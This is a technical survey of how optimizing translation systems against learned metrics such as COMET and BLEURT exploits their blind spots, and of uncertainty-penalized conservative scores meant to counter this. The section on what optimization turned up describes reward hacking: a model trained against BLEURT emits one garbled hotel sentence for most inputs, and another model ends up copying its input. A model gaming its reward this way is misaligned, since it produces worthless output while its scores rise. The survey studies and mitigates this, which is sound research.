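# Uncertainty-penalized and conservative scoring with learned evaluation metrics

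## Learned metrics, how optimization exploits them, and the idea of a conservative score

A learned metric is a neural network that predicts how a human rater would score a generated text. The best known in machine translation are COMET and BLEURT. Researchers built them to compare finished translation systems, but developers now also use them inside those systems to pick the best of several draft translations or to train the translation model. This second use causes problems because a search for high scores finds both good translations and translations that the metric scores too high.

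Uncertainty-penalized scoring is one proposed remedy. The metric estimates how far each score may be from the human rating, and the system subtracts a penalty that grows with this estimate. The result is a conservative score. A candidate is selected only if its original score is high and its estimated error is small.

### What a learned metric computes

Older metrics compare strings. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, and chrF does much the same with characters. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen et al., 2024) describes COMET as a language model pretrained on multilingual text, with an added final layer that outputs one number. Its input is the source sentence, the translation and a reference. Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation from the source alone, without a reference. QE matters for what follows because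 a system translating new text has no reference to check against.

Learned metrics are trained to match human ratings, most of them from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs shared tasks. Under direct assessment (DA), an annotator rates a whole segment from 0 to 100. Researchers usually standardize these ratings, so that 0 means average and a negative number means worse than average. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), an annotator marks each error and labels its type and severity, and the score is a weighted sum of the errors. WMT has since moved from DA to MQM and to a lighter scheme called ESA, but DA still supplies most of the training data, according to Zouhar and colleagues.

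Nearly all of those ratings concern ordinary machine translations, and COMET behaves oddly on anything else. Zouhar and colleagues gave it Ukrainian output where the task called for Russian. The average score was 0.797, against 0.853 for real Russian translations and 0.463 for fluent Russian sentences on unrelated subjects. Empty lines also got positive scores, and in roughly one case in 400 an empty line outscored a real system's translation. Nobody submits empty lines to a shared task, but such scoring errors can cause problems when a system searches for high-scoring output.

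### Three ways to optimize a metric

The simplest method is reranking, also known as best-of-n. The translation model generates n candidates for a sentence, a QE metric scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes it possible to use a metric that needs a reference. No reference exists, so the other candidates stand in for it. Each candidate *h* gets its average score against all of them,

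$$\text{MBR}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(x, h, h_j),$$

where *u* is the metric, *x* the source sentence and the *h_j* are the candidates. The highest average wins, which in practice favours the candidate closest to the consensus. It is expensive: n candidates need about n² comparisons where reranking needs n calls.

The third way is through training, with minimum risk training and reinforcement learning both adjusting the translation model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. These adjustments accumulate over thousands of steps, and the model can drift to outputs it would never have produced at the start.

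The output with the highest metric score tends to be one that the metric overrates. Each score is true quality plus an error, so picking the highest score favours candidates with favourable errors, even if the errors average out to zero over all candidates. With 100 equally good candidates and independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's score exceeds its quality by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, and the gap grows with more candidates. Real errors are also correlated across candidates. If a metric hardly reacts to some kind of mistake, it overrates every candidate that contains the mistake, and a wide enough search will find one. This leads to overoptimization, in which the optimized score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

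### What optimization has turned up

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the search to find out what COMET misses. They drew 100 samples per sentence from German–English translation models and used different metrics to choose among them. In one German sentence a musician leaves his band in 1970, but the candidate chosen with COMET gave the year as 1980. After a manual check, 4.4% of numbers were wrong in the translations chosen with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET model and 16.6% with the 2021 one. They then used hand-written rules to introduce errors into correct translations. Changing a number lowered the 2020 model's score by 0.037 on average and changing a name lowered it by 0.068, while the same kind of change to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232. Retraining COMET on some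 61,000 deliberately corrupted examples narrowed the gap but did not close it. The study covers one language pair and translation models that were modest even then, so the percentages will not transfer, but COMET's insensitivity to numbers and names probably will.

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that an English–German model trained against BLEURT converged on a garbled German sentence praising a hotel's location and staff. The model produced this sentence word for word for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, regardless of the source, and a near-identical variant for another 386. BLEURT scored the hotel sentence 0.83 against the reference "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.87 against the reference "123". Over the training run, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero and COMET went deeply negative. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal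 adversarial translations. They trace this one to hotel reviews in the training corpus, which made the model likely to generate it during training. Training against BLEURT stayed stable for translation into English, however, and training against COMET raised COMET by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15% without producing anything like the hotel sentence.

Both studies mostly compare metrics with other metrics or with simple rules. Human ratings are better evidence, and their results are more mixed. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) found that reranking with COMET's QE version raised COMET scores but lowered human ratings on all four of its datasets. Ratings fell from 3.62 to 3.25 on a five-point scale for English–Russian, and by a negligible 0.01 in the mildest case. But MBR decoding with COMET, and reranking with a tuned mix of several QE metrics, often produced translations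 that people rated higher, mainly when the translation model was small.

Two years later, *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) found that these gains had largely disappeared. The study sampled 128 candidates per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and collected MQM ratings on six language pairs, with only one rater per translation. Selecting with a single neural metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step without using a metric. In four combinations of metric and language pair, raters judged the selected translations significantly worse than greedy output, even though other neural metrics not used in the selection scored them significantly better. In one example, a seller explains in Chinese that an item has not shipped yet, but the translation ranked highest by both MetricX and XCOMET,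 two strong metrics from 2023, says that the item is out of stock. Kovacs and colleagues hypothesize that earlier gains came from fluency, which large language models now have anyway, so only the losses in accuracy remain.

The same study hints that using several metrics could help, since disagreement between them may indicate a problem. A third metric, CometKiwi, gave the out-of-stock translation the lowest score of the eight shown, and selecting translations by average rank over a varied set of metrics did significantly beat greedy decoding.

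All the metrics so far date from 2020 to 2023. There is less evidence on newer ones, but it is consistent with the earlier results. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to language models that act as judges. Selecting Chinese–English translations with one such judge, Prometheus 2, raised the average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8, so replacing the metric with a language-model judge does not by itself remove the problem. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained translation models by reinforcement learning against MetricX-24, a leading QE metric that runs from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). When the target language was Chinese, MetricX-24 gave −2.36 to a Korean translation of one sentence and −3.08 to an English paraphrase of it. In some language directions, training amplified such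 errors until the model repeated its input. Liu and colleagues patched the reward by hand with a language detector and a check that source and target words align, an approach that works for failures someone has already noticed.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding, and that human ratings would supersede it. For its 2026 translation task, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate all submitted systems, apart perhaps from obvious outliers, and to stop dropping weak ones based on automatic scores. WMT judges the 2026 metrics by their correlation with human ratings. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) claims much higher correlation for a reranker that compares candidates with each other and counts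 votes. Better correlation helps, but it describes the average candidate, and a search can still select a single candidate that the scorer badly overrates.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Fixing known failures one at a time leaves the unknown ones in place. A metric that also estimated how reliable each of its scores was would be a more general solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (Glushkova, Zerva and colleagues, 2021) describes one possible version. It modifies COMET to produce many slightly different scores for the same translation, takes their mean, and treats their spread as the metric's uncertainty, written σ.

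Their opening example is the English sentence "She said, 'That's not going to work.'" One Russian translation means "that's not willing to work", and its human rating is −0.815, well below average. Plain COMET gives it 0.586. The uncertainty-aware version gives it 0.149, with a 95% interval from −0.92 to 1.22, which just includes the human rating. For a correct translation with a human rating of 0.768, the uncertainty-aware version gives 1.023 and a much narrower interval, from 0.673 to 1.374.

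Those intervals correspond to a σ of about 0.55 for the bad translation and 0.18 for the good one. Subtracting one σ from each mean gives scores of −0.40 and 0.84, which are much closer to the human's judgment. The penalty weight, λ, is the number of σ's to subtract. However, part of the correction for the bad translation came from averaging many scores, before any penalty. Plain COMET already ranked the two translations correctly, so a reranker choosing between them would have made the right choice without the averaging or the penalty.

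The penalty changes a decision only when an overrated candidate has the highest score. Suppose such a candidate scores 0.9 with a σ of 0.5, and a sound rival scores 0.8 with a σ of 0.1. At λ = 1, their penalized scores are 0.4 and 0.7, so the rival wins. If the overrated candidate also had a σ of 0.1, it would stay ahead whatever the value of λ.

The effect of the penalty depends on which kinds of uncertainty σ captures. Glushkova and colleagues list four sources. Disagreement among human raters and few or poor references are aleatoric sources, meaning that the noise is in the data and a better model would not remove it. Free, non-literal translations and text from unfamiliar domains are epistemic sources, where the metric lacks knowledge that more training could supply. Epistemic uncertainty seems to be the relevant kind for catching exploitation, since a hotel review offered as the translation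 of every source text is extremely unfamiliar output. A penalty on aleatoric uncertainty would lower the scores of translations merely because people disagree about them. Wrong numbers in a translation are harder to classify. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained model underneath COMET represents different numbers almost identically. If so, repeated runs of the metric could all miss the same error and agree closely.

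The metric's uncertainty, σ, is also distinct from the translation model's uncertainty about its output, and only σ bears on whether to trust the metric's score. Earlier work used the translation model's uncertainty to estimate quality, having found that translations tend to be better when the model's output varies less. But either uncertainty can be high while the other is low. When a source sentence has a dozen good translations, the translation model spreads its probability across them, although a metric may score each one accurately. The translation model can also put nearly all its probability on one translation of a kind that was absent from the metric's training data.

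The Russian example is a single sentence pair that no optimizer selected. It doesn't show whether σ is still larger on the outputs a metric overrates once a system has searched for the highest-scoring ones, or whether the difference is large enough that subtracting σ leads the system to choose translations that people rate higher.

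## How a metric can estimate its own uncertainty

COMET outputs a single score, with no indication of how far it may be from the human rating. Developers can estimate this uncertainty by running several versions of the metric and measuring how much their scores differ, or by training a network to predict it directly. The methods range from adding almost no computation to taking a hundred times the usual amount, and they do not all measure the same thing.

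The idea of a metric estimating its own uncertainty is older than neural metrics. Beck, Specia and Cohn (2016), in *Exploring Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, predicted how long a professional translator would need, per word, to correct a machine translation. They described each sentence pair with 17 hand-designed features and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model built on the assumption that inputs with similar features have similar outcomes. A function called the kernel defines how quickly that similarity fades as the features get further apart. For a new sentence pair, the model gives a normal distribution over the correction time per word, which is narrow if the training data contains many similar pairs and wide if it contains few.

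A normal distribution also gives some probability to negative correction times, which are impossible. Beck and colleagues therefore had the model learn a transformation of the time scale. On 2,525 French–English sentences, the best such model cut the average negative log density of the true times (lower is better) from 1.04 to 0.75, while the mean absolute error barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.48. Two models can be about equally accurate and still differ a lot in the quality of their uncertainty estimates. Beck and colleagues also suggest a rule much like a conservative score, which is to send a translation to a human corrector only if its predicted quality is high and the uncertainty is low.

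Gaussian processes suited small datasets (the largest here had 2,828 sentences), but Glushkova and colleagues judged them uncompetitive with neural metrics and hard to combine with such metrics. A reduced form is still used in work on reward models, which are scorers trained on people's preferences between responses. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes SNGP, which adds a Gaussian-process layer on top of a neural network and constrains the network to preserve meaningful distances between inputs. SNGP needs only one run per input.

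### Comparing several versions of the metric

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at every step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. Glushkova and colleagues ran COMET 100 times on the same translation with a dropout probability of 0.1, both in the pretrained language model and in the layers above it. They treated the resulting scores as draws from a normal distribution and computed its mean and variance,

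$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat q_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat q_i-\mu)^2,$$

where $\hat q_i$ is the score from pass *i* and *N* is 100. If there were only five passes, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, then μ would be 0.4, σ² would be 0.02 and σ would be about 0.14.

Each pass in effect uses a slightly different network. These networks should disagree more on input that doesn't resemble the training data, so the spread of their scores is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. But training never compares this spread with the metric's actual errors.

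Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training and works on any metric that already has dropout layers, but it has to run the metric many times for each score. With 100 passes per score, reranking 100 candidates takes 10,000 passes instead of 100, and MBR decoding over the same candidates would take about a million. That much computation is tolerable for evaluating a finished system, but hardly for choosing every sentence a system outputs.

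Dropout can also make the score itself worse, since part of the network is missing on every pass. In *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025) found that the average of 100 dropout scores correlated at 0.281 with human ratings, compared with 0.327 for one ordinary pass. Glushkova and colleagues had seen no such loss with an earlier version of COMET. Zouhar and colleagues also tried taking the score from an ordinary pass and only the spread from the dropout passes, but the spread then tracked the score's errors much less well.

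A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained versions of the metric. Glushkova and colleagues trained five COMET models from different random starting points, ran all five on each translation, and again took the mean and variance of the scores. Five models need five times the training, five passes per score and memory for five networks. The averaged score is usually a little more accurate than any single model's. An ensemble also provides a worst-case score, which is the lowest score that any member gives.

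A standard deviation computed from only five independent, normally distributed scores is typically off by about a third, compared with about 7% for 100 scores. Some differences in σ between candidates will therefore be due to chance. A more serious limitation is that all five models start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same ratings, so they can share blind spots such as COMET's insensitivity to numbers.

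### Putting σ on the right scale

Neither method gives a σ in the units of the human ratings. Glushkova and colleagues found that its size depended heavily on the dropout probability, the number of passes and the language pair. They corrected this with a linear rescaling of the variance,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{cal}} = a\,\sigma^2 + b,$$

choosing *a* and *b* on held-out human ratings so that, for example, intervals meant to contain 80% of the ratings contain roughly that share.

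The effect of this correction on the ranking depends on the penalty. With the variance-penalized score, μ − λσ², *b* lowers every candidate's score by the same amount and *a* rescales λ, so calibration changes the ranking only as a different λ would. Calibration matters more for the lower confidence bound, μ − λσ, because adding a constant under the square root shrinks the gaps between the candidates' σ values. Two candidates with a raw σ of 0.1 and 0.3 differ by 0.2. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.16, their calibrated values are about 0.41 and 0.50, a difference of about 0.09. A calibration that improves the intervals can therefore weaken the penalty's effect on the ranking unless the system also uses a larger λ.

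As a baseline, Glushkova and colleagues gave every translation the same variance, equal to the metric's mean squared error on the held-out ratings. This produces reasonable intervals on average, but it is useless for reranking because the uncertainty penalty lowers every candidate's score equally.

### Training the metric to output a variance

Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation*, trained COMET to estimate the noise in human ratings from the input. The spread between versions of a metric does not directly measure this noise. Ordinary training minimizes squared error, which amounts to assuming that ratings are equally noisy for every input. But raters probably disagree more about a long sentence that requires specialist knowledge than about a simple one. Statisticians call noise that varies in this way heteroscedastic, and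 the method heteroscedastic regression.

The change to the network is small. Its last layer outputs two numbers instead of one, the score μ and the logarithm of the variance, log σ². (Using the logarithm guarantees that σ² is positive.) For a human rating q*, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(q^*-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2.$$

This is the negative log density of the human rating under a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², apart from a constant. The fraction grows as the error increases relative to σ. The logarithm grows with σ, which keeps the network from predicting a large σ for every input.

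If a score misses the human rating by 0.4, the loss at σ² = 0.04 is about 0.39, because the estimated uncertainty is too small for such an error. The loss falls to −0.42 at σ² = 0.16 and rises again to 0.08 at σ² = 1. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, here 0.16.

The network's input doesn't include the human rating, so it cannot predict each translation's squared error exactly. Its best prediction for inputs it cannot distinguish is their average squared error. It therefore learns which kinds of input tend to have large errors.

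The loss also changes how the network learns to score, because each example's gradient with respect to μ is proportional to the error divided by σ². The same error produces a gradient 25 times smaller when σ² is 1 than when it is 0.04, so ratings that the network predicts to be noisy have little effect on training. This is useful if they really are noisy. But if a translation is merely hard to judge, the network can lower its loss by raising σ² instead of learning to score that kind of translation.

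Zerva and colleagues use the method to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, particularly from poor references and inconsistent ratings. It is not a reliable guard against exploitation, because training fits σ² only on the training set, and the network extrapolates σ² to very different inputs just as it extrapolates the score. Such a network might assign a large σ² to the hotel sentence that BLEURT overrated, but the loss gives no reason to expect this.

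A heteroscedastic metric needs only one pass and takes about as long to train as an ordinary one, but it has been hard to reproduce. Zouhar and colleagues found no public model, and the one they retrained with the published code, adapted to current software, had a correlation of 0.247 with human ratings, compared with 0.327 for their ordinary COMET. They attribute the lower correlation to a failed reproduction rather than a flaw in the method, because the original work used a much older version of the COMET code.

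### Learning from raters who disagree

When several people have rated the same translation, the noise is partly visible in the data. Zerva and colleagues describe the raters' scores with a normal distribution whose mean μ* and variance σ*² come from the ratings, and they train the metric's own distribution to match it. Their measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For normal distributions it is

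$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{(\mu^*-\mu)^2+\sigma^{*2}}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^{*2}} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The best σ² is now the squared error plus the variance among the raters. With the same error of 0.4 and a rater variance of 0.09, it is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, so σ is 0.5. As the rater variance shrinks towards zero, the best σ² approaches the squared error alone, as in heteroscedastic regression.

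WMT's direct assessments don't record how much raters disagreed, so Zerva and colleagues had to train this version on the 2020 MQM ratings alone, which cover only English–German and Chinese–English. Each segment had three annotators, so the variance estimates are rough. Agreement also doesn't prove quality, since raters who all overlook an error produce a small σ*².

### Combining noise and disagreement between passes

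A heteroscedastic metric can also run with dropout switched on. Each of *M* passes then gives a score and a variance, and Zerva and colleagues add up the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_M)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sigma_j^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

Suppose three passes give scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and variances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. The variance of the scores is about 0.027 and the average of the variances is 0.12, so the total is about 0.147 and σ is about 0.38. The average variance, which estimates the noise in the ratings, makes up more than four fifths of the total.

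Since the calculation keeps the two terms separate, a system could subtract only the epistemic one. That seems better for preventing exploitation, although Zerva and colleagues used the sum because they wanted to predict the metric's errors, not select translations. Estimating both terms requires a specially trained metric and a lot of compute, with 100 passes per score in their experiments.

### Training a second model on the metric's errors

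A metric's errors on its training data understate its errors on new text, because training fits its scores to the ratings in that data. Direct uncertainty prediction (DUP) therefore learns from errors the metric makes on data outside its training set. Zerva and colleagues first trained an ordinary COMET model on ratings from WMT 2017 to 2019. They ran it on rated translations from 2020 and recorded the absolute error |μ − q*| between its score μ and the rating q* for each one. They then trained another network of nearly the same design to predict this error from the source, the translation, the reference and COMET's score, and tested it on 2020 data they had set aside.

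Writing ε for the true absolute error and $\hat\varepsilon$ for the predicted one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DUP}} = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\hat\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\hat\varepsilon^2.$$

This loss has the same form as the heteroscedastic loss, and for a group of similar inputs it is minimized when $\hat\varepsilon^2$ equals their mean squared error. DUP therefore predicts the root mean squared error for that kind of input, which is somewhat larger than the average absolute error. Zerva and colleagues also tried simpler losses that penalize the squared difference between predicted and true errors, and these performed about as well. Initializing the error predictor with the trained COMET model's weights helped slightly.

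DUP needs a second model, so it roughly doubles the computation for each score. It also needs a second set of human ratings that the metric was not trained on. Since the error predictor takes COMET's score as an input, the two networks must run one after the other. Zouhar and colleagues also built a version that leaves the score out, so both networks can run at the same time.

Zerva and colleagues present DUP as a way to capture epistemic uncertainty, but they acknowledge that it learns the total gap between a score and a new human rating, which also includes the rater's noise. The choice of held-out translations is a more practical worry. They were ordinary WMT submissions, so the error predictor was trained on few, if any, examples of the translations that a search for high scores finds. A developer could run such a search, have people rate the winning translations, and add the results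 to the held-out data. The predictor would then learn about known kinds of exploitation, but the developer would need new human ratings every time a search found another kind.

### One model that outputs a score and an error

Zouhar and colleagues combined the score and the error prediction in a single network, which they call Instant Confidence COMET. It scores translations without a reference, and its last layer outputs a score μ and a predicted absolute error *e*. The loss is

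$$\mathcal{L} = (q^*-\mu)^2 + \beta\,\bigl(|q^*-\mu| - e\bigr)^2,$$

where β sets how much the error prediction counts.

The second term depends on the score as well as on *e*, so ordinary training would change both to reduce it. Suppose the human rating is 80, the score is 78 and the predicted error is 10. The predicted error is too large and the network should lower it, but the network could also reduce the second term by making the score worse. With β = 1 and *e* held at 10, a score of 75 would give the lowest total loss, even though it is further from the human rating than 78.

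Zouhar and colleagues prevent this by blocking the gradient, the signal used in training to adjust each output, so that the second term can change *e* but treats the score as fixed. The two outputs still share almost all of the network, so the error prediction can affect the score indirectly, but this effect seems small. Across five values of β from 0.2 to 1.5, the correlation with human ratings was between 0.309 and 0.330, compared with 0.327 for the same model without an error output.

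Instant Confidence COMET takes almost exactly as much computation to run as ordinary COMET, so it is the easiest of these estimators to use inside a translation system. Training took about eight hours on one data-centre GPU. Unlike DUP, it learns from errors on the same examples that train the score, and these errors may become too small as the score fits its training data. Zouhar and colleagues describe its prediction as epistemic uncertainty, but as with DUP, the error it learns from includes noise in the rater's scores.

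Its output is also on a different scale from a standard deviation. The squared loss makes *e* an estimate of the mean absolute error, which is about 0.8σ for normally distributed errors. When Zouhar and colleagues need a standard deviation for another algorithm, they multiply the predicted error by √(π/2), or about 1.25. A λ tuned for one estimator therefore does not transfer to another, and comparing penalties at the same λ can be misleading.

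The same paper introduces Early-Exit COMET, which also estimates the error of its scores. COMET's language model has 24 layers, and the early-exit version gives a score after each one, together with a prediction of how far this score is from the one after the last layer. If the predicted distance is small enough, the computation can stop early. The prediction doesn't measure the distance from the human rating, so an exploited translation can have an early-exit uncertainty near zero because every layer overrates it.

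### Predicting quantiles

Almost all the methods so far produce a σ that doesn't distinguish overrating from underrating. A translation that the metric tends to score 0.4 too low gets the same penalty as one it tends to score 0.4 too high, although only overrating leads to exploitation. Quantile regression can separate the two. Zerva and Martins (2024) applied it to translation metrics in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, as far as they knew for the first time.

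A quantile is a value below which a given share of cases fall. If the 5% quantile for a translation is −0.3, there is a 5% chance that the human rating is lower than −0.3. To learn the quantile at level τ, training uses the pinball loss. For a prediction *v* and a human rating q*,

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau = \begin{cases}\tau\,(q^*-v) & \text{if } q^* > v,\\ (1-\tau)\,(v-q^*) & \text{if } q^* \le v.\end{cases}$$

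At τ = 0.05, a rating 0.4 above the prediction gives a loss of 0.02, and a rating 0.4 below it gives a loss of 0.38. Because the loss is 19 times as large for a rating below the prediction as for one equally far above it, training lowers the prediction until only about one rating in 20 falls below it. At τ = 0.5, the loss is the same on both sides, and the prediction settles at the median.

For a 90% interval, Zerva and Martins fit the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The median is the score, and its distances to the other two quantiles give separate uncertainties for lower and higher ratings. The method doesn't assume a normal distribution. That suits translation ratings, since a fluent sentence may probably deserve a high rating but still have some chance of containing a serious error.

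The 5% quantile is already a conservative score, so a system could rank candidates by it directly, without subtracting a multiple of σ. If the ratings were normally distributed, it would equal the lower confidence bound with λ = 1.645. To get a stronger or weaker penalty, a developer would have to retrain for another quantile or scale the lower distance. Like heteroscedastic regression, the method learns its spread from the training ratings and has to extrapolate on unfamiliar output.

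Zerva and Martins also tested a much cruder estimator that needs no training and applies only to quality estimation. They scored each sentence pair twice, swapping the source and translation the second time, and used the absolute difference between the scores as the uncertainty. The idea is that a good translation should also work in the opposite direction. The method takes two passes and measures only the metric's consistency, so it doesn't specifically target either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

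All of these constructions can be used with metrics other than COMET. Zerva and colleagues applied several of them to BLEURT and to UniTE, another learned metric, but found that heteroscedastic regression gave useful results only with a metric that takes the source sentence as input.

### Language models as judges

A language model that acts as a judge writes its rating as text, so developers have had to estimate its uncertainty from other sources, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible rating. If a judge gives a probability of 0.1 to a rating of 2, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the mean is 4.1 and the standard deviation is 0.83, which a system could use as μ and σ. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a more elaborate method by Wagner and colleagues, who prompt the judge to justify every possible rating as if it were correct and derive a confidence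 from the resulting probabilities.

Developers can also prompt the judge for a confidence score, or have it rate the same text several times and measure how closely the ratings agree. Repeated rating resembles Monte Carlo dropout, except that the randomness is in the words the model generates. According to *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, earlier studies found that token probabilities were biased and unstable and that stated confidence was often too high. Repeated rating has shown similar problems, and it multiplies the cost of an already expensive judge. The paper instead builds intervals around the judge's ratings with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets their width from held-out human ratings.

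*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes linear probes, small linear models that use the judge's internal activations to estimate how likely its verdict is to be correct. A probe adds little computation because the judge produces those activations anyway. The same paper describes overconfidence in judges as well established, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested three ways of computing confidence on 14 models to diagnose the problem. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) calls uncertainty estimation for judges an emerging but limited area of research.

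Much of this work also concerns verdicts, such as which of two answers is better. Confidence is then the probability that the verdict is right, not a distance on a quality scale, so one would have to convert it before subtracting it from a score. An estimate of σ for a numerical rating can go directly into the formulas for a conservative score.

### What each estimator costs

For the translation metrics, a pass in the table is one run of a full network on one translation. The figure of 100 passes for dropout comes from the published experiments. Fewer passes need less computation but give a noisier σ.

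| Estimator | Passes per score | Extra training | Uncertainty it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 | None | Epistemic |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | Four more copies of the metric | Epistemic |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 1 | Retrain the metric with a variance output | Aleatoric |
| KL fit to several raters | 1 | Retrain on translations with several ratings each | Aleatoric, mainly rater disagreement |
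| Heteroscedastic regression with dropout | 100 | Retrain the metric with a variance output | Both, as separate terms |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 2 | A second model and held-out human ratings | Total error |
| Instant Confidence COMET | 1 | Retrain the metric with an error output | Total error |
| Quantile regression | 1 if one network outputs all quantiles | Retrain with the pinball loss | Spread of ratings, separately above and below the score |
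| Swapping source and translation | 2 | None | Neither kind in particular |

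## Theory: when subtracting uncertainty should help and when it cannot

A metric's estimate of its own uncertainty doesn't determine how a system should use that estimate. Statisticians and reinforcement learning researchers have studied how to choose among options with uncertain values, and their results give conditions under which penalizing uncertainty leads to better choices. The winning score is usually too high, which is the most familiar argument for a penalty but doesn't justify one by itself.

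### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem for analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is correct on average, the recommended option tends to be worth less than its estimate. Its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. So its estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds the best option's true value, and the difference for the best option is zero on average.

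Suppose a metric scores equally good translations with independent normal errors of mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The winner's score then exceeds its true quality by an average of 1.54*s* with 10 candidates, 2.51*s* with 100, and 3.24*s* with 1,000. This average grows slowly with the number of candidates *n* and never exceeds *s*√(2 ln *n*).

Equally good candidates are the worst case. When one option is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins on merit, and its own score has no bias. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the best one wins 73% of the time and the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54*s*, compared with 0.85*s* for three equal options. (The original paper gave 0.22*s*, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributes to an error in their simulation.)

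Errors that all candidates share also reduce the effect. One of the paper's examples, reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), has two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and a high estimate wins. If the errors are always identical, this falls to 50%, and the winner's estimate is correct on average. A metric that overrates every translation of a source sentence by 0.2 therefore does no harm in reranking.

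*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, points out that the curse makes the winning candidate's score too high but does not necessarily make that candidate the wrong choice. If all scores are equally noisy and nothing else is known about the candidates, the highest-scoring one is still the best choice. Rescoring the winner with a second metric whose errors are independent could correct its score, but would not change which candidate wins.

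The uncertainty penalty is meant for cases where some scores are much noisier than others, which makes picking the highest score unreliable. Suppose one candidate translation has a true quality of 1 and a score with a standard deviation of 0.1, while 99 others have a true quality of 0 and scores with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those 99 scores is about 2.5 on average, so a system that picks the highest score will almost always return a bad translation.

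### Four conservative scores

The lower confidence bound (LCB), μ − λσ, and the variance-penalized score, μ − λσ², subtract a penalty from the mean, while the worst-case score takes the lowest score in an ensemble. A system can also choose the candidate with the lowest probability of falling below some acceptable quality *t*. If the true quality *q* follows a normal distribution around the mean score, this probability is

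$$P(q<t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose an ensemble of five metrics scores two candidate translations, A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Five ensemble scores | 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81 | 0.95, 0.70, 0.98, 0.62, 0.95 |
| Mean, μ | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.014 | 0.150 |
| Worst-case score | 0.78 | 0.62 |
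| LCB with λ = 1 | 0.786 | 0.690 |
| Variance-penalized score with λ = 1 | 0.800 | 0.818 |
| Probability of quality below 0.70 | Practically 0 | 17% |

B has the higher mean, but A has the higher worst-case score. At λ = 1, A ranks higher on the LCB, but B ranks higher on the variance-penalized score. B's mean is higher by 0.04 and its σ by 0.135, so A ranks higher on the LCB once λ exceeds 0.04/0.135, or about 0.30. The variances differ by only 0.022, so A ranks higher on the variance-penalized score only if λ exceeds about 1.8.

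The value of λ for the variance penalty depends on the units of the scores, so it means little unless the metric's scale is also given. If the metric used a scale from 0 to 100, the mean scores would differ by 4 and the variances by about 222, and the variance penalty would favour A once λ reached 0.018. The LCB's threshold would stay at λ = 0.30, because σ has the same units as the score.

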